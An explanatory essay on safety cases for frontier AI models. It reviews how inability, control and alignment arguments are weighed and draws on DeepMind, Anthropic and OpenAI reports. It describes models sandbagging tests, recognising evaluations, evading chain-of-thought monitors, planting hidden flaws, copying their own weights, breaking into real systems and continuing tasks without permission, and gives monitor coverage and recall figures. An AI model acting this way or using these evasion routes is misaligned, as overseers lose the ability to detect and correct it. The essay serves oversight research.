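# Safety-case evidence for deployed AI models: which security, monitoring and interpretability methods can be relied on now

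## What a safety case is and how its evidence is weighed

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has newly introduced.

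Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Until then, regulators had mostly checked whether operators complied with rules. The regulator then began to set a goal and leave the operator to show how its plant met it, on the reasoning that the people who build and run a fast-changing technology are best placed to find the means, and that prescriptive standards lag behind. Later accidents led other industries to adopt the method: the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and most recently the builders of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died.

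The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to run the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe, and requires that argument to be about outcomes rather than process. A developer that reports running the best available tests still has to explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable.

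Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is less certain. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted them because the idea looked sound, without conclusive evidence that they reduce accidents. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Some assurance scholars, including Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), think that AI researchers have so far adopted the name more than the method.

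### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that the evidence is meant to support. An argument connects a large claim to smaller ones, and evidence is attached to the smallest claims, which can be tested. Practitioners also record defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undo a claim or break a step in the argument.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent, a model that writes and submits software on its own, to write product code. The top claim is that over the next three months the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Nobody could tell whether this claim had failed without a definition of unacceptable harm,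 which the paper gives as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

The argument then divides the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes: 1 in 20,000 for harm that involves human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes by the agent, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim at odds with the company's. These figures add up to the total only if every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. The argument includes this condition as a warrant, a statement on which a step depends, and attaches a defeater to it because nobody has yet tried the sorting rule on mixed scenarios, such as one in which a malicious employee and a scheming agent both contribute.

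For scheming that reaches people through product code, the case rests on three claims: the agent lacks the ability to sabotage the code, oversight of the code catches any sabotage, and physical controls on the robot prevent injury even if bad code ships. The company would support each claim with evidence, such as test scores for the agent or trials of the robot's controls, but most of this evidence does not exist yet. The paper lists eighteen defeaters, and several rated high in severity remain open. The agent might act faster than its overseers can respond. Tools and memory might give the deployed agent a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked. The paper also states that the figure of 1 in 10,000 has not been derived from anything.

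An open defeater shows where evidence is missing, and it can change which decision the case addresses. Barrett and colleagues could not make a case for deploying the agent as they had first framed it. They widened the system to include extra controls, and narrowed the decision from whether to deploy to whether to pay for building those controls and gathering the evidence.

### What the cases guard against

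Safety cases for frontier AI address three threats. People may misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack. A misaligned model, one that tends to act against what its developer or user intends, may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. And someone may steal a model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

Unlike the other two, theft of the model's weights does little damage by itself. It matters because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitors, so claims about those safeguards don't apply to the stolen copy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats secure weights as a prerequisite for any argument that relies on safeguards. A developer that cannot show its weights are secure has a gap in its safety case, however good its monitoring.

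The list of three is incomplete. A model without harmful goals can still cause harm by being unreliable, so RobotCorp's case has a branch for mistakes. Threats also combine, as when a malicious user and a misaligned model both work toward the same harm, and a developer that assesses each threat separately can miss this.

### Three lines of argument

Clymer and colleagues compare the main arguments for an AI model's safety to the reasons a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may be free and able to steal but not do so. The corresponding arguments for a model are inability (the model cannot cause the harm), control (safeguards would stop it) and trustworthiness, which other writers call alignment (the model would not try). They add a fourth argument for the future, deference, in which people accept the word of a credible AI adviser. In 2024 they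 judged existing systems far short of that.

To argue inability, a developer asks a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, to list ways an unrestricted model could cause the harm. The team designs safe proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to complete to carry out any of those plans. The developer then trains the model on demonstrations of the tasks to draw out abilities that ordinary prompting might miss. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm. This inference is strong only when the model fails by a wide margin, because new tools or better prompting may turn a near success into a success after release. The argument also stops holding as models improve. Barrett and colleagues expect it to become unusable for the most capable systems, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when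 they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A control argument starts from the assumption that the model is capable of causing harm and that it or its users will behave as badly as possible. The red team looks for the best available strategy for causing harm and tries it against the safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the result supports a claim about the model only when it runs within them. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for deploying its Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally, for use by the company's own staff and systems, and presented it as an inability case. Barrett and colleagues call it a control case because it relied on assumptions about how well the company monitors its own systems. Customers who buy access to the model do not get that oversight.

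A trustworthiness argument needs good behaviour across a wide range of tests and a reason to think that it will continue in service. The second is harder to establish because users will put the model in situations that the testers never tried, and rare inputs may set off behaviour that no test sampled. A model might also behave well during testing because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances. Two years later, Barrett and colleagues knew of no published alignment case that a customer could rely on in any setting.

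Developers combine these lines of argument. OpenAI says it relies on closed environments and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls as the model gains broader access. A reader of such a case has to work out which line of argument supports each claim, because a result that supports one line may not support another.

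### Whether a method is available

Evidence also differs in whether the method behind it exists outside a laboratory. Three grades cover the possibilities:

- In use and measured: the method runs on a model in service, and there is a published result on how well it works.
- In use but unmeasured: the method runs on a model in service, without a published result on how well it works.
- Prospective: researchers have proposed the method or shown it in research only, and it cannot yet support a claim about a model in service.

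The first two grades are easy to confuse, because an announcement that a safeguard exists reads like evidence that it works. OpenAI's statement that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools establishes that monitoring is in use. To show that the monitoring works, the company has to add a figure such as recall, the share of truly harmful events that a detector flags. Even then, the detector may do well on staged incidents and badly on real ones. The grade therefore establishes only that there is evidence to weigh, and the strength of that evidence has to be judged separately.

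### What a passed test is worth

A test result supports a claim to the extent that the result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. This principle guided the review reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by an overlapping team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026).

Suppose that before an audit the chance that a model is unsafe is 10%. A safe model passes the audit 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass; 100 are unsafe and 50 of those pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passed is unsafe is

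50 / (50 + 855) ≈ 5.5%.

The audit has nearly halved the risk. Now suppose that the unsafe model can often tell that it is being tested and behaves itself, so that it passes 90% of the time. Ninety unsafe models get through instead of 50, and the chance becomes

90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%.

A pass now gives the developer almost no evidence that the model is safe, even though the audit, the pass mark and the certificate are unchanged. The only difference is how an unsafe model would have scored, and the developer cannot learn that from the result. The developer therefore needs separate evidence about evaluation awareness, meaning whether models recognise the test.

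By the same arithmetic, an audit would have to catch more than 91% of unsafe models for a single pass to lower the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 1%. A second audit helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent passes on the weaker audit, which catches 50% of them, would lower the chance to about 3%. But if an unsafe model gets past both audits for the same reason, the second pass adds little.

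Real cases can rarely be calculated this neatly. The reviewers of DeepMind's evidence left numerical estimates out of their main text because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, they sorted the evidence into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They reported that the close examination this required was more valuable than the output. The calculation above also seems best used for working out what to ask about a test, and its figures should not be trusted.

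### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. This approach is known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that its benefit depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail at the same time, the combination fails 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

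Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between, and a modest overlap does most of the damage. Take two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful events. If the misses are independent, both miss the same event 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). Suppose instead that some shared cause defeats both safeguards in 5% of events. Each still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of events each must miss about 5.3% for reasons of its own. The chance that both miss is then

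0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 5.3%,

more than five times the figure for independent safeguards. A third safeguard with the same weakness would bring it down only to about 5.0%, because no number of layers exposed to the shared cause can get below the 5% that it accounts for. And a developer who measured each safeguard alone would find a 10% miss rate in both situations, with no sign of which one it was in.

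DeepMind's case may contain an example of this. The company argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being watched and by whom). Since the model would need both abilities, showing that it lacked either one should be enough, so each finding appears to back up the other. Barrett and colleagues point out that both findings rely on the same kind of proxy test. If a model can hide its ability in one test, it can perhaps hide it in the other.

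### Five questions for ranking evidence

Safety-case evidence has no agreed scoring scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and whose new practices often fit poorly with established risk management. Five questions still help considerably in ranking one piece of evidence above another.

The weight of a piece of evidence depends partly on whether it bears on a load-bearing claim, one without which the case's conclusion would fail. The same evidence can bear on such a claim in one case and not in another. DeepMind's published argument depended on its tests of stealth and situational awareness. RobotCorp's case contains the same tests, but there they support only the claim that the agent lacks the ability to scheme, and its authors expect to delete that part and rely on oversight and physical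 controls. Further work on the tests would therefore have strengthened DeepMind's case a good deal but hardly helped RobotCorp's.

The DeepMind reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the more important claim, that the model lacks such stealth in deployment. Both judgements used the same evidence, but it came from tests and so gave weaker support for the claim about deployment. Ordinary safety testing has a similar gap. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in November 2026 that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

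Evidence is more reliable if it holds even when the model is uncooperative. A model that deliberately underperforms can spoil a test of its abilities, and the audit example shows how hard this can be to notice. Barrett and colleagues rate a model's recognition of tests as a serious defeater for RobotCorp's inability argument, but as irrelevant to its control arguments, which already assume a hostile agent. The second rating is a little generous, because tests of control measures can also depend on a model's effort. OpenAI checks its containment, the technical limits on what a running model can reach, partly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. If those models held back, the containment would look stronger than it is. Such evidence is stronger when human attackers, or models that the developer has better reason to trust, have also tried to break the same containment.

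A safety case written for one model may not hold after an update. RobotCorp's case ties its claim to an exact combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions, and an updated agent may not merge code again until the company has revalidated it. Buhl and colleagues instead sketch a margin that allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, after which the developer has to write a new case. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of capability it regards as critical, and assumes that if a model stays below that threshold, the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. The reviewers object that situational awareness makes for a better product, so the developer is working to create an ability that the case depends on the model lacking. That objection is hard to answer. Evidence about a network boundary may carry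 over to a new model more easily than evidence about behaviour, but only while the new model is no better at getting through it.

Another question about the evidence is whether an outsider can check it. Six people reviewed DeepMind's case, working about one day a week for three months. They had the published documents and very little contact with the company, but still found problems that affect what the case can support. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also counts against its premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm, since one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. The reviewers could not examine the oversight itself because DeepMind had not described it in enough detail. Kumari reports that the large developers still do much of their testing in-house. Evidence from the real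 setting is often hard for outsiders to check, because the figures closest to actual use come from private traffic and internal logs, which outsiders can inspect only if the developer allows it.

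## How a case for a model in use differs from a case for a hypothetical one

Much of the early work on safety cases for frontier AI concerned models that had not been built. In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of how a developer might defend the use of a future, more dangerous model, and asked what evidence would be enough. A year later, in a pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic (2025) asked what conclusion the existing evidence supported for Claude Opus 4, which its staff and customers were already using. That conclusion is weaker than those Anthropic had hoped to reach in the sketches.

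### The 2024 sketches

The sketches describe a hypothetical model at ASL-4, an AI Safety Level that Anthropic had not yet defined. The hypothetical developer cannot rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or commit sabotage by slipping flaws into software, hiding its abilities or motives until release, or corrupting the tests and monitors it helps to run. Ordinary tests cannot resolve this uncertainty, because a model with these abilities could tamper with them.

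One sketch relies on interpretability, and looks for signs of a harmful plan in the model's internal computations. Another relies on control. Its reasoning starts from a simple product:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

In the control sketch, the developer tries to limit the second factor and makes no claim about the first. A weaker model that the developer trusts sorts every response into safe, unsure or likely malign, and staff investigate the likely malign ones. To test this monitor, the developer trains an attacker to do as much harm as it can in simulated situations that the attacker cannot tell from real ones. The developer hopes to show that a malign model would have at most an X% chance of causing serious harm unless more than Y% of its outputs were likely to raise an alarm. In the third sketch, the developer studies the model's incentives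 and tries to show that the last stages of training did not turn it malign.

The three sketches leave X and Y as placeholders, and all their evidence is hypothetical. Anthropic judged that none of them fully dealt with sabotage. Nobody knew how to generate simulations that were realistic and varied enough for the control sketch. That sketch is also weak against a model that hides a dangerous ability until the model is stolen, because the thief would not run the monitor. The sketches served their purpose of helping to choose research topics, but a developer could not have used them to decide whether to release a model.

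### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

The pilot covers what Anthropic calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It leaves out harm that people cause on purpose. Anthropic makes three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.
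- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next, although it may still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

In the previous section's terms, the first two are inability claims and the third is a trustworthiness claim. Anthropic did not think these claims were sufficient, so it also examined nine pathways by which sabotage could lead towards catastrophe. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be, then graded the factors that reduce the risk.

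| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Protection from lack of motive | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help later misaligned models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate on both | Strong | Moderate |
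| Leaking company secrets | Rare, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying its own weights out and running independently | Rare, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored inside the company for a long period | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

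The first two claims help most where the plan is difficult, because a model that makes visible mistakes and writes down its intentions would probably get caught. The third helps most where the plan takes many separate acts, which would require a stable goal. Leaking requires neither skill nor persistence. Anthropic considered it the least well protected pathway and the most likely to produce a significant incident, though one far from directly catastrophic. Opus 4 leaked nothing in a small test of 11 scenarios, each run 10 times. But even if those 110 runs were independent and resembled real work, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic accepts that a few leaks could do outsized damage.

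Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but they could not agree on a probability. In the post that accompanied the release, they explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they found it, and the term might imply that they had shown it to be below a level fixed in advance.

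No decision depended on the pilot report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, would have required such a case only if Opus 4 had crossed a threshold of ability in AI research, and the company had determined that it had not. Although Opus 4 was already in use, the report left out most evidence from after its release so that the same argument could extend to later models. Anthropic has since published further reports in February, April and August 2026.

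### What changes when the model exists

Someone writing a sketch can choose where the model will work. One version of the control sketch allows only a short list of approved uses inside the company, each with its own analysis. The pilot had to describe how people at Anthropic already worked. They used Opus 4 widely through Claude Code, which lets the model edit files and run commands. Claude Code asked users to approve unusual commands, but this review gave little protection against a harmful command that looked relevant to the task. Most users let code changes through automatically, sometimes while holding permissions that are supposed to involve a second person. These habits directly affect the chance of sabotage, and a hypothetical deployment would be unlikely to include them.

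Real use also leaves records. During one model's first week of internal use, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 Claude Code sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so that looked most suspicious. These records matter because tests can misstate how often a model misbehaves in production. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes models that often reason about what a test is looking for. Contrary to what one might expect, they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but their failure rates could not be used as estimates of the rates in production.

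Safeguards in a case for a working model have to be running already. In the control sketch the monitor reads every response. At Anthropic a monitoring model checked 10% of code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. In a trial on subtle, artificially generated attacks, a monitor built on Sonnet 3.7 had a recall of 50% at a setting that raised false alarms on about 0.1% of internal traffic. Suppose, crudely, that these figures together give a 5% chance of catching any one attempt. (The real coverage was higher, because the monitor also read the earlier actions in a session.) A single act would escape 95% of the time, but fifty independent attempts would all escape only

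0.95^50 ≈ 8%

of the time. Sparse monitoring can thus support a claim about repeated sabotage while offering little against one leak. The attempts do have to be independent. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak against deliberately poor research work, even though that takes many acts, because the model might do it without ever mentioning it in its chain of thought. The monitor could then miss every instance for the same reason.

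Anthropic put the measures it had not yet built in an appendix. It thought that a monitor that covered most internal use and could stop the model mid-action might cut the risk more than tenfold, but it did not count this reduction in its conclusion. The one exception was for poisoned training data, where it counted future improvements in auditing as weak protection because the poison would have to survive later checks. That is reasonable for a harm that would occur only through a later model, provided the better checks are in fact developed.

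A deployed model also has predecessors, and Anthropic used Opus 4's similarity to Sonnet 3.7 as evidence. Sonnet 3.7 had behaved in wide use much as it had in testing, and Opus 4 came from similar training at a moderately larger scale, so its test results were probably a fair guide to its behavior in use too. The argument has some force, but the two models performed differently on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden harmful task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. With its chain of thought switched on and monitored, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time, while Opus 4 never did because it kept mentioning the hidden task. With a private scratchpad, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 16% of the time.

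In another test, each model had 5,000 chances to plant a flaw, some of them audited. To win, it had to plant at least one flaw without ever planting one under audit. The audited items looked like test questions and the others like messages from real users. Opus 4 won 75.3% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 won 6.3%. Anthropic called the increase concerning, although the test questions were easy to recognise. The argument from similarity holds only if skills like this change slowly, and here the success rate rose twelvefold within one generation.

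The pilot states many of its own gaps. Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's full capacity for sabotage, it expected to have missed significant behavioural traits, and it had made no significant use of interpretability. The most awkward gap concerned the training of the chain of thought, which is safer to rely on for monitoring if the model has not been trained to make it look good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot, and its questions revealed miscommunication inside Anthropic on this point. The training of Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 had probably discouraged them from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic moved away from the practice for newer models. METR and an internal review team endorsed the assessment of the risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence.

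A case for a model in use also expires. The pilot lists findings that would put it in doubt, such as a new model trained with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Another is a new model whose reasoning has improved by as much as the frontier advanced in three months of early 2025. A third is a new model working in a setting where one of the pathways applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.

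Anthropic stopped collecting most of the evidence for its pilot report on 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. The case covered Opus 4.1, a moderate improvement on Opus 4, after a lighter audit found no major new concerns. It did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the newest models available to Anthropic's customers when the report came out. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models showed more evaluation awareness.

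### Why inability arguments wear out

In 2024 Anthropic thought the cleanest argument for the safety of existing models was that they lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which included tests of stealth and situational awareness, made the same kind of argument.

An argument that a model lacks an ability weakens as the model improves, well before the conclusion becomes false, because the model fails the tests by a smaller margin. Tests of stealth and situational awareness also become least trustworthy as the model approaches the threshold, because it would use those abilities to fake a low score.

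The pilot shows how one failed claim can weaken others. Anthropic listed the model's weakness as a direct protection for only some of the pathways, but relied on it almost everywhere. Its audit of the model's goals was credible partly because Opus 4 seemed unable to fake good behaviour across hundreds of simulated settings. Its simple monitoring seemed adequate because the model was clumsy. If the second of the three claims failed, the third would lose much of its support too. Anthropic expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments and safeguards.

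A year later, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), concludes that such monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will, but grants that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. A developer could hardly repeat DeepMind's argument for a model like Astra. Developers can still make narrower inability claims, as OpenAI did when it judged that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, fell short of its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

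### Three borderline examples

Whether a model counts as in use is not always obvious, and the answer can differ between claims in the same safety case.

A model used only by its developer's staff still counts as fully in use for the purposes of evidence, because it has real permissions, tasks and logs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Anthropic focused its pilot on internal use because a model tends to get its most powerful access there first, close to large amounts of computing power, and because sabotage there could affect later models. The developer therefore needs a safety case before wide internal use begins, rather than waiting for a public release.

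Outsiders can see little of the evidence for such a case. OpenAI has taken a step towards changing this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining claims, including claims about whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from the published findings, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

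A released model might instead gain new tools, such as access to a customer's payment system, while its weights stay the same. Earlier findings about its goals still provide some evidence, but nobody has tested what the model does with this access, which may make a new form of harm possible. The pilot deals with this only indirectly. It would come into doubt if a new method halved a model's failure rate on the sabotage tests, or if a major government came to rely heavily on an AI model for important decisions, but giving an unchanged model a new tool does not by itself meet any of the conditions. Anthropic concedes that customers can connect Claude to whatever they like and will not always tell the company what the effects could be. RobotCorp's case, described earlier, handles this better because it ties its claims to the agent's permissions as well as to the model version.

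When a developer retrains a model under the same name, the model changes but its permissions and monitors stay the same. Anthropic treats almost any further training as producing a new model, because small amounts can significantly alter alignment. It exempts patches that it does not expect to affect alignment and that use less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes behaviour. Larger changes require at least a partial repeat of the audit, and until that is finished, the claims about the model's goals are hypothetical again. The name does not reliably show whether the pilot covers a model. Opus 4.1 was within its scope despite the new number, but a substantially retrained Opus 4 would have been outside it until Anthropic had audited it.

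### Cases for training, and what protects each stage

A model can also do harm during training, before it is deployed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

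The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) summarises the practices under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should also track how often it recognises tests, and block further progress if the rate exceeds a set limit. They should withhold the chain of thought from automated graders, so that the model does not learn to tailor it to them. Developers should attack their own sandboxes, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and use a live monitor with high recall that can pause a run.

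These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training and work in different settings from released ones, so evidence gathered under the guidelines does not automatically transfer to deployment. A customer can learn little about the agent on a laptop from a result about a monitor in a closed research environment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

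*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had described safety cases as an aspiration. These approved cases probably fall well short of what an aviation regulator would expect.

The same month, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies on containment, including a ban on live internet access for frontier training. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report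 on the policy, OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and watches particularly for attempts to bypass restrictions or send out sensitive data.

Pre-release review has stopped at least one model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and continued tasks without asking permission.

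The order makes practical sense, since a model cut off from the internet is not much use to a customer. It also means that OpenAI relies more on alignment, the hardest of these protections to demonstrate, as the model's access grows.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan think most safety cases for AI start too late. In the industries that developed the method, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI literature is mostly about whether a finished model may be released, and that its answer is based on testing the model and finding nothing wrong. They compare this with aircraft engines. Manufacturers do test engines, but the claim that an engine is safe rests on decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash would not be enough to support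 it.

They think a developer's choices about training data, model design and management all belong in the case. They also object to a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker models, arguing that a more capable and less transparent system may have an even greater need for a careful organisation around it.

The pilot came out about five months before their paper and already addresses part of this criticism. Anthropic examined versions of the model from earlier in training, discussed how it had handled reward hacking (a model's habit of exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward), and described who reviews code and who can see the model at work. The exercise also changed how the company trained later models. But the pilot still assesses a largely finished model as it stood in one summer, and most of its assurance comes from what testers did and did not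 find.

OpenAI's rules apply earlier, since a research job needs an approved case before it runs, and their three stages cover a model from training to public use. But OpenAI's training guidelines stop where deployment begins. Feakins and colleagues criticise this kind of division because decisions at one stage affect the evidence at another. For example, pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought during training made it less reliable for monitoring the model in use, and a deployment case that ignored training would have left out the reason.

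## A current case read claim by claim

The pilot's successors apply its approach to much stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons in 186 pages. In the misalignment section, Anthropic makes eight claims about the models it had on 15 July 2026 and concludes that the risk is low. One ground for this conclusion is a study of the training process, which partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late.

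The section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company does not plan to release. Anthropic staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

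Anthropic's definitions of misalignment start from single computations rather than whole models. A computation is misaligned if it can affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. This includes a harmful plan that never appears in the model's text, but not an honest mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls the definitions solid first attempts.

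Misalignment counts as known if Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have it, in the form and at the strength in question. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it. Anthropic calls misalignment severe if it could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe, which closely follow those in the pilot.

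Accidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show why the distinction matters. A misconfiguration connected Claude models to the real internet while their instructions said they were offline, and some broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic at first found three such incidents, comprising six test runs, in roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have got online. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would almost certainly have included a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs, but it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six of these.

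Broad testing and early internal use are therefore good evidence against pervasive misalignment but weak evidence against the context-dependent kind. To argue that context-dependent misalignment is tolerable, a developer has to rely more on limits to the harm and on safeguards during deployment. thezvi doubts that it is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. In the first case, tests that the model can recognise would not reveal the problem.

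### How the claims combine

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that its safeguards do not prevent, and divides it into five parts:

risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent + other pathways + deliberately engineered

The first three parts cover misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic breaks each of them down further:

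part = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Capability tests |
| 2 | Harm from known misalignment | Low | Behaviour seen in tests and use |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Earlier models, models made misaligned on purpose, the training process, alignment assessment |
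| 4 | Harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low | Weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3, limits on ability |
| 5 | Mitigation of harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Monitoring and other safeguards |
| 6 | Mitigation of harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | The same safeguards |
| 7 | Threat modelling | Sufficient | Judgement about possible pathways |
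| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Difficulty of the act, lack of motive |

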